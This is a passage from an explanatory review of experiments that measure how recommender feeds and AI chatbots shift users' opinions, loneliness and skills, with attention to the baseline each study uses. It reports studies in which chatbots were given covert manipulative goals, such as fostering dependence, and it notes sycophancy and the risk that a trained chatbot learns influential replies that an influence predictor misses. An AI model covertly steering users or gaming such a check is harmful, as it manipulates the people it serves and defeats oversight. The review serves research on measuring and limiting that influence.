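Researchers have not settled the matter. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that neither kind of inaction is always safe and tries to identify when offsetting is desirable. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that elapsed time matters, because reversing an old change can harm people who have since made decisions based on it. For example, someone who learned Spanish from an app may have moved to Madrid. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, to penalise its agent only once for each effect.

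The term "safe shifts" also gives the baseline more authority than it has in this earlier work. For Krakovna and colleagues, a baseline represents what would happen by default, which may be bad, and is used to separate out the outcomes that the agent did not cause. Carroll and colleagues use the natural course as a region where things "shouldn't go too bad". If someone is sliding into a gambling addiction, the natural course can be a fair baseline for measuring what the feed caused but still a terrible thing to steer towards. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that, in their own scheme, a no-intervention baseline falls short when a person's existing preferences already involve addiction or violence. They also let the baseline vary with the setting, so for a teaching system it might be the progress a pupil would make with a human tutor.

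### Real users and language models

No published work appears to have trained a recommender on real people with a penalty for departing from natural preference shifts. The closest experiments address narrower problems. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, from Facebook's research division, studies how a recommender and its user can push each other towards problematic content, and tests ways of limiting this in simulations, on real datasets and in a large experiment on a live recommender. Engagement fell by 30% in the simulation but improved in the live experiment, so protecting users need not reduce engagement. But engagement doesn't measure how far users' preferences moved from a baseline.

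In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content as users' interests change. Their test starts from real film data but simulates how those interests change. Their method also requires someone to label content as harmful, a judgement that the natural-shift baseline was meant to avoid.

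Researchers working on language models have applied such penalties more to actions than to changes in users. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise a language-model agent when its overseers score an action differently from a cautious default. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does measure changes in a listener, but uses them to train a small language model to persuade. The model's reward after each turn is half the increase in the listener's belief, so the rewards over a conversation add up to half the difference between the final and initial beliefs. Penalising the size of that difference instead would give a chatbot a starting-state baseline, but it would have the usual drawback of also discouraging the chatbot from correcting a user's mistake.

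A natural-shift baseline for chatbots would need a forecast of how the same person would have developed without the conversation. Language models can simulate users, but they are poor at changing one attribute of a person without changing others. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested 13 models by switching one attribute of a simulated person and checking everyday choices that should not have depended on it. Even when the instructions said that the person had no preference in those matters, the choices shifted in 38% to 76% of test scenarios, depending on the model. A designer who compared simulations of a user with and without the conversation could mistake such shifts for the chatbot's influence.

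The simulated user can also change how the chatbot behaves. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users of personalised models and found that the models' replies to simulated users were more sycophantic and more opinionated, partly because simulated users converse differently from people. A penalty tuned on those conversations would correct for flattery and opinions that real users encounter less often.

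## Social media deactivation and holdout experiments

Researchers can pay real people to stop using a system instead of simulating a user without it. In a *deactivation experiment*, randomly chosen users give up a service for some weeks while others keep it. In related experiments, people stay on the platform, but researchers replace its algorithmically ranked feed with a simpler one. Both designs measure a baseline on real people, though most of them had already used the system for a long time.

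### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some of 2,897 people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater well-being, knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

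Polarisation fell modestly. *Issue polarisation*, the gap in policy opinions between the two parties' supporters, fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. *Affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other, fell by 0.06 SD, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for one. After the first week, the experiment therefore compares people paid to stay off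 the platform for five more weeks with people free to return to it.

On a typical day during those five weeks, 15–20% of the deactivation group used the platform despite agreeing not to, compared with close to 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this by scaling up the difference between the groups. For example, if deactivation cut use by 83%, a difference of 0.083 SD between the groups would imply an effect of 0.10 SD for giving up the platform completely. The estimates in the table are adjusted this way, except for the last row, which compares time spent on the platform after the payments stopped.

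| Effect of deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD | Close to zero |
| Affective polarisation | −0.031 SD | −0.030 SD |
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Later time on the platform | −23% | −15% |

The drop in participation was statistically significant and came mostly from online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. The effects on knowledge and affective polarisation were not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They also found no significant effect on issue polarisation, and could rule out one larger than 0.04 SD. They suggest that the 2018 result may have differed because people encounter politics through many other sources during a presidential campaign, or because the two experiments used questions about different issues.

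The small effect on political knowledge combines two changes in opposite directions. People who left Facebook were 0.098 SD worse at telling recent news events from invented ones. They may also have become better at recognising misinformation, such as the false claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but that improvement was 0.042 SD and not statistically significant. If both changes are real, Facebook was giving its users more news and more false beliefs, and a single knowledge score would miss most of its influence.

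Among people who left Facebook, support for Trump over Biden fell by about as much as if 1.3% of Trump's voters had switched to Biden. An effect of that size would matter in a close election, but it just missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The effects on related attitudes were also smaller than the researchers would have expected from such a change in votes.

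### Who takes part and what they do instead

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 experiment, and about one in 530 ended up in the final sample. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook's users on race, party, education and activity, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. Everyone in the sample was willing to leave Facebook for the money offered, so if the people a platform influences most are also the most reluctant to give it up, the sample will have excluded them.

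How people spend the time they free up also affects the result. In the subsample whose phones the researchers tracked, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Leaving Facebook increased daily use of Instagram by about 2 minutes, other social apps by 8 and news apps by 1, which together replaced about a quarter of that time. Instagram users had only about 16 minutes a day to replace, and about 8 of those went to other social apps. The Instagram experiment therefore partly compares Instagram with its competitors.

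This is the right comparison for some purposes, such as predicting what would happen to a company's users if its app closed, because they could still switch to its competitors. But if a regulator wants to know how all such apps together affect people, an experiment in which users move from one app to another will understate that effect. It would also miss changes that happen only when many people leave at once.

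### Keeping the platform and changing the feed

Deactivation cuts a person off from friends, groups and messages as well as from the algorithm that ranks the feed. To isolate the algorithm's effect, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, as part of the same collaboration with Meta.

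According to Iyer's (2023) summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people with the chronological feed used the platforms much less and moved some of their time to other apps, including 2.19 hours to TikTok over the study. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their affective and issue polarisation, political knowledge and turnout did not differ significantly from those of people who had kept the algorithmic feed.

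Ranking may still affect opinions despite this result, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and their effects may cancel out. For example, less incivility might reduce hostility between parties while more misinformation increases it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a much narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This changed affective polarisation within ten days.

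Iyer reports that other teams in the Meta collaboration tested narrower changes. One removed reshared posts, and another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected polarisation. These experiments differ from Piccardi and colleagues' in platform, year and choice of posts, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. But a company that found no effect from one alternative feed couldn't conclude that its ranking was harmless compared with every other feed.

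### When the control group's feed changed

The control group in Guess and colleagues' 2020 Facebook experiment may not have seen the platform's usual algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Meta designed these changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election.

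Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views in the ordinary feed that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. This period overlaps with the second half of the experiment. They argue that a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed could have come from the temporary changes.

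Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100. If the temporary changes had cut the number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 items, or about 68 if the changes applied only from 3 November. By this rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by between 22% and 32% rather than 40.9%.

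The two papers define untrustworthy content differently, so these figures are only illustrative. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. The temporary changes may also have had an effect larger than 24%, because the election probably brought a surge of misinformation that would otherwise have raised the share.

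Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers could not learn from it that the system under study changed partway through. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta's changes had made unusually cautious, so its result on polarisation is weaker evidence about the algorithm that Facebook users have in ordinary months.

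The baseline here was stable, but the system researchers wanted to compare with it was changing, which is a different problem from the usual one of choosing the wrong baseline. Bagchi and colleagues note that outsiders still don't know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what each one did, and that a company could improve its algorithm whenever it knew researchers were studying it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

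In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which meant researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

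On an index of opinions about policy and current events, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made people 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the same index (0.02 SD). A small sample cannot explain the lack of a detectable effect, since the comparison for switching off included 3,759 people and the one for switching on only 1,206. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

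Two of the individual questions show the pattern clearly.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Negative towards Zelensky | Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 40.9% | 25.2% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 41.0% | 23.4% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 40.2% | 22.4% |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who switched away from it kept following the same accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations still affected what people saw after they stopped using it. At the end of the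 experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had used the chronological setting throughout.

Deactivation sometimes affects political views when switching to a chronological feed does not, possibly because people who deactivate Facebook stop seeing the accounts they follow there, while people who only change the feed still see them.

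However, people had chosen their original feed, and those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, and the effects of switching the algorithm on and off still differed. They could not rule out differences in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react more strongly to an algorithmic one.

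### Leaving a system and never having had it

The X results suggest that removing a system does not necessarily restore the user who would have existed without it. To make the difference explicit, let Y(p, n) be a user's opinion given their past p and their present n, where 1 means having the system and 0 means not having it. The system's whole influence on a current user is then

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)].

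The first bracket is what changes when the user leaves, and the second is what remains of the system's earlier influence afterward. Deactivation experiments and experiments that replace the algorithm with a chronological feed estimate only the first.

The Zelensky figures illustrate the two parts. Suppose users of the two feeds would have been alike if they had started on the same one, which the experiment can't guarantee. The algorithm's whole influence is then 41.0 − 33.4 = 7.6 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off removes only 0.8 of these points and leaves the other 6.8, so an experiment that did only that would have found almost no effect.

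Even 7.6 points might not be the algorithmic feed's full influence. That feed was X's default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before opting out. The remaining influence might also fade after seven weeks, as people unfollow accounts or encounter other views.

These two quantities correspond to different baselines. An experiment that withdraws the system suits a default-action baseline, which starts from the user as they are now. It cannot estimate the natural preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues use, which start from the user's first contact with the system. If a company used deactivation results to estimate what a user would be like without the system's influence, it would mistake all of the system's lasting effects for the user's own preferences.

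### Withholding a feature from the start

A platform can avoid much of this problem with a *holdout group*, a random set of users who don't get a new feature when it launches. Nobody has to volunteer or accept payment, and the comparison can run for years.

Twitter created a holdout group when it introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, by keeping some users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, to compare how widely politicians' posts spread among people with and without the algorithm. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Gauthier and colleagues note that this was well before Elon Musk bought the company.

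The study measured what the algorithm showed people but did not measure how their opinions changed. If Twitter had also surveyed both groups over the years, it could have estimated how the algorithm affected opinions from its introduction onwards, including effects that would persist after users switched it off. This would have come closer to a comparison with the original user than any deactivation experiment can.

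Such a holdout group still wouldn't show what people would have been like without Twitter, because its members used the platform and saw posts by people whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. People leaving the platform can also bias a long comparison, though this is mostly not a problem in a short one. If the algorithm makes people stay, the holdout group will lose more of its casual users over time, and comparing only those who remain will mix the algorithm's effect on opinions with its effect on who keeps using Twitter. The company would also need to follow up those who left.

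### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

While an experiment is running, a difference in behaviour can come from what people see or from how they have changed. Someone who clicks less on a page crowded with adverts may be tired of adverts or may dislike the ones on that page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising team studied this problem. The team wanted to measure *ads blindness*, a lasting fall in users' tendency to interact with adverts, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*.

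In their *post-period* method, two random groups receive different treatments for a while and then both receive the same one. Any remaining difference must come from the users, because everyone now sees the same kind of page. The researchers note that much of their approach would also work for questions unrelated to adverts, such as how often people visit a website.

A company could measure something close to Pearl's natural indirect effect by giving one group the tailored feed and another the default feed, then switching both to the default feed and comparing their clicks in this post-period. The natural indirect effect was 4 clicks in the earlier example, where clicks are match times taste.

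If both groups instead get the tailored feed afterwards, the group that had the tailored feed first makes 12 clicks and the group that had the default feed first makes 4, a difference of 8. The size of the lasting change therefore depends on which feed the researchers use to measure it. In this version, the group that had the default feed first also sees the tailored feed with the taste they formed on the default feed, which is the combination that a path-specific objective requires. Subtracting the 2 clicks they would have made on the default feed from their 4 clicks gives the natural direct effect of the tailored feed.

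The method can create this combination because it separates in time the feed that shapes a user's taste from the feed on which their clicks are measured. It does not recover the reward that a feed produces while it is still changing people, which is where the recanting witness problem arises. The researchers must also measure clicks quickly, since a few weeks on the same feed will start to make the groups alike. And if the system personalises posts using each user's history, the two groups won't get the same treatment, because they will also differ in the data the platform has stored about them.

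After the election, both groups in the 2020 deactivation experiment could use their accounts freely, but the people who had spent six weeks away from Facebook still spent 23% less time on it. This change in habits lasted at least until the end of December. When the researchers surveyed the participants again that month, they found no significant differences between the groups in affective polarisation, confidence in the election or views of Trump.

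Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) stress in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the effect during an experiment does not always predict the effect once users have adapted. In a post titled *Focus on the Long-term*, glinden (2022) explains that more adverts bring in more revenue at first, but their average quality falls and people learn to ignore them. Based on its findings, Google halved its advertising on mobile devices.

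This case complicates the argument for removing every reward that passes through the user. Google had a reason to show fewer adverts because it would lose money if its users stopped looking at them. A path-specific objective that treated users' attention to adverts as delicate would also remove this incentive to show fewer.

### Opposite changes behind an average of zero

An average effect of zero can hide opposite changes, as in the two-step feed, and the 2020 deactivation experiment may be an example. Leaving Facebook had almost no average effect on issue polarisation, but Allcott and colleagues found that issue polarisation increased among strong Democrats. It fell among strong Republicans, although that change was not statistically significant.

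Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook may have made the opinions of both Democrats and Republicans more favourable to the Democrats. That would move strong Democrats further from the other party and strong Republicans closer to it. The first change raises an index of polarisation and the second lowers it, so the average change could be near zero even if almost everyone's opinions had moved.

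## Randomised trials of AI chatbots and their control groups

Chatbot trials use a wider range of control groups than the social media experiments. Some researchers compare people who talk to a chatbot with people who carry on as usual. Others give the control group a different chatbot, a person to text, information cards or the same task without help. Each control group represents a different baseline, so the same chatbot can look harmful in one trial and helpful in another.

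Suppose a group of people would have the following average loneliness scores, out of 10, after a month of each activity. The numbers are invented.

| Activity | Loneliness | Effect of the warm chatbot by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Talking daily to a warm chatbot | 5.0 | |
| Life as usual | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Talking daily to a neutral chatbot | 5.0 | 0 |
| Talking daily to a useless chatbot | 5.3 | −0.3 |
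| Texting another person daily | 4.3 | +0.7 |

All four effects are correct, but only the first shows what happens to people who start using the warm chatbot and otherwise live as before.

### Life as usual

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 French adults, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

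The people asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so training a chatbot on such ratings would have rewarded conversations that, on average, left people worse off.

According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), participants in the control group kept up their usual AI use and recorded the days when they discussed personal matters with it. The baseline is therefore a person who uses AI as usual and whom nobody has encouraged to confide in a chatbot.

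The main estimate in the analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the difference in outcomes between everyone who received the instruction and everyone who did not, whether or not they followed it. This estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to prompt its users to chat daily, because some of them would ignore the prompt too.

The effect of talking to the AI is usually larger than the effect of being instructed to. Suppose people given the instruction talked on 15 days on average, the control group talked on 3, and the instruction raised loneliness by 0.06 SD. If every day counts equally, each extra day adds 0.06 / 12 = 0.005 SD, and 28 days of conversation would add 0.14 SD compared with none. But the trial relied on participants to report how often they talked. If the first group overreported and talked on only 9 days, the same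 calculation gives 0.28 SD.

This calculation also assumes that the instruction affects people only through their conversations with the AI. An instruction to discuss personal problems every day could make people dwell on those problems, even if they didn't discuss them with an AI. The analysis plan lists rumination as one way the conversations might do harm, but the trial can't separate the effect of rumination from that of the AI because its control group lives as usual. Adding a group that writes about its problems in a diary could make it possible to separate them.

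People who already confided in an AI every day would have done so in either group, so the trial shows little about how the habit has affected them. A statistically significant result could also be small, because the expected 8,000 people finishing the trial would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations.

A therapy chatbot had the opposite result against a similar control group. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a trial at Dartmouth College in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people using the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The two results are compatible because the Dartmouth team designed its chatbot for treatment and its control group was waiting for help, whereas the French participants came from the general population and used whichever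 AI tool they liked.

### Another version of the chatbot

A company choosing between designs may want to compare two versions of its own product. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial of this kind with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They found no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

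This doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect on loneliness. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the differences between versions would have been zero even if every version had made people lonelier by the same amount. The trial could also have missed modest differences. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the calculation behind the French plan's 0.06 SD gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.22 SD, before any adjustment for people's earlier answers.

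The trial's clearest finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so this finding has more than one possible explanation. Heavy use may have harmed people, but those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may also have used the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps only partly, because someone's life can get worse during the month.

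Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, and they could add the pattern to strengthen this behaviour or subtract it to weaken the behaviour. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different strengths of the pattern and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool talked to it only once during the month.

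The trials provide two baselines. Comparing different strengths of relationship-seeking within the first trial shows what it adds to a month of conversation, and comparing the first trial with the second shows what repeated conversations add to a single one. Neither baseline includes people who never talked to the model.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless chatbot did not affect loneliness in their experiments, a helpful one reduced it slightly, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one reduced it most. One 15-minute conversation with the friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. In a further study, people talked to it every day for a week, with similar results.

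The useless chatbot is a good control for testing whether warmth matters, since both groups spend the same 15 minutes typing to a machine, but it is a poor approximation of life without a chatbot, because few people would otherwise spend their evenings typing to a useless one. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a daily chat could lower someone's loneliness from 5 to 4 every evening and still leave it at 5 every morning.

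### Another person, or a diary

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Some texted a supportive chatbot every day, others texted a randomly chosen student, and a third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students felt less negative immediately after texting either the chatbot or another student. After two weeks, however, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and the chatbot group was as lonely as the journal group.

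UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) adds that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and the researchers suggest that caring for someone else may help reduce loneliness. If so, a chatbot that scores well on empathy could still be a poor substitute for a friend.

Texting between a student and a stranger is a demanding baseline, because most chatbot users don't have a researcher to pair them with someone their own age. Journaling is closer to what they might otherwise do, and compared with journaling, the chatbot neither reduced nor increased loneliness.

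### Information cards that also take sides

Researchers who study persuasion often use reading material as the control. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over cards with information on them.

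The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both chatbot conditions. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they instead told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The trial therefore measures what the model can do with a hidden aim. Since neither condition represents an ordinary assistant, it doesn't measure how often the model would influence people without such an aim.

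The researchers had also selected the cards to favour one side. Suppose people start at 50 on a 100-point scale of agreement, the cards move them to 60 and the chatbot moves them to 68. The chatbot has moved people 18 points, but its effect compared with the cards is 8 points. The 8-point figure measures how much more a persuasive conversation moves people than one-sided reading does. A regulator who wanted to know how far the chatbot had moved people from their original views would need the 18-point figure.

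Both figures are available for beliefs, because participants rated their agreement before and after. But participants decided only at the end whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money, so any estimate of the chatbot's effect on behaviour depends entirely on the control group.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and that these effects differed between subjects and countries. They also found that the model's frequency of using manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

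### Ten minutes of help, then none

The trials so far have measured people while they still had the chatbot or just after they finished talking to it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI and then removed it, as in the post-period method Google used for adverts.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 73%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

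Part of this gap may be an artefact of the exclusions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they also excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people in the AI group could copy the answers. Together, the exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

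Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone took a short test before any AI appeared, and they used that test to decide whom to exclude.

| Unaided problems | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first experiment | 57% | 73% |
| Solved, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Skipped, second experiment | 10% | 7% |

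The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6 but remained significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that AI help lowered people's unaided performance and weaker evidence that it made them give up. Liu and colleagues report further evidence for both effects from a third experiment, on reading comprehension, with 201 people.

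In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group. Since they had received no more help than the control group, they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the first test. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

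The control group in these experiments practised during the first stage, so its members may have improved while the AI group stayed the same. Someone employing a tutor would care about the gap whether the AI group had got worse or had only failed to improve. But someone who uses AI to avoid fractions would not otherwise have practised them, so the right comparison for that person is a group that spent ten minutes on something unrelated. The experiments also tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months.

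### Regular users who stop

Among studies of people who already use AI every day, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the Facebook deactivation experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

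The people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group. They also felt more supported and saw people in person more often. Their mood, general well-being and working time did not change significantly.

This seems to match the French trial, in which extra conversations with AI made people lonelier, but the French and American participants used AI differently. The French participants talked about their feelings and problems, whereas 84% of the Americans said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Some of the Americans described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas once they stopped using AI. An assistant could therefore increase loneliness without discussing it, by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

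Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating how much of the effect came from changes in people's social lives. More time spent socialising accounted for a 0.025 SD fall in loneliness. In a separate analysis, greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for a 0.054 SD fall. They call these analyses exploratory. They randomised AI use but not socialising, so something else that made people both more sociable and less lonely could have produced the same figures.

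More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where about 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. This may be because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. A reanalysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but it could adjust only for traits the researchers had recorded.

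Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 SD among the 442 who answered. The two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Stopping also reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. We would expect this if AI gradually displaced other habits, but early adopters differ from later ones in many ways.

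Like social media deactivation studies, this trial can't show what its participants would have been like if they had never started using AI. A smaller study of people giving up AI, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), followed ten South Korean workers through diaries and interviews. It describes their experiences but has no control group.

AI companies could better approximate the original user by withholding a new feature, such as voice or memory, from a random holdout group. The well-being research OpenAI and Anthropic have published uses other methods. Besides the 981-person trial, Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 users of its chatbot Claude and found that their well-being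 was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used the chatbot. Without a holdout group, such data can't show whether a way of using AI improves well-being or whether people who are doing well tend to use AI that way.

Long trials with an AI-free control group are also becoming harder to run. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment on political attitudes with 600 to 900 people, in which the control group would not have access to one particular AI tool. The proposal acknowledges that those people might use another. If they did, the control group would gradually become a second treatment group, and the measured effect would shrink even if AI was changing everyone's views.

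### Predicting influence well enough to penalise it

A company could use trials like these to choose between finished chatbots, but not to score individual replies during training. Detecting a difference of 0.06 SD between two versions takes about 4,000 people in each group, and training involves too many replies to test each one on people. A training penalty would instead need a model that predicts how a conversation will change someone.

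In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well current language models can do this. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For a user who felt lonely, the statement was that AI can provide emotional support.

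The best models' predictions had a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with people's actual changes in belief, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models systematically overestimated how much people would change, while others systematically underestimated it.

A consistent error is easier to fix than the low correlation. If a predictor always gives half the true change, a company can measure this on fresh human data and double the penalty. But if the company keeps only replies with a predicted influence 2 SD below average, a correlation of 0.4 and a linear relation mean their true influence will be only 0.8 SD below average. Training could make this worse, because a chatbot that earns reward by influencing people would learn to produce influential replies that the predictor wrongly scores as harmless.

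Penalising manipulative language would not solve this. Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation and found that their scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Google DeepMind similarly found that manipulative techniques don't reliably predict success. A filter based on such methods could therefore miss chatbots that change people's minds and flag ones that don't.

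The baseline for these predictions is the user's opinion just before the conversation. To compare the chatbot with a balanced article instead, a company would have to predict the user's opinion after each and subtract one from the other. If the two predictions have independent errors with the same variance, the error in the difference has twice that variance, while the difference itself may be much smaller than the change in opinion after either the chatbot or the article.

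To avoid penalising good advice along with harmful steering, a company would also need a separate standard, such as the citizen deliberation that the benchmark DeliberationBench uses. Users' loneliness and unaided skill may change over months without any single reply having a noticeable effect, so a prediction about one conversation is of little use for assessing them. To measure those outcomes, a company would have to run a new trial on the trained chatbot, with a control group that matches the baseline it wants to protect.

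## When everyone is influenced: spillovers and population-wide change

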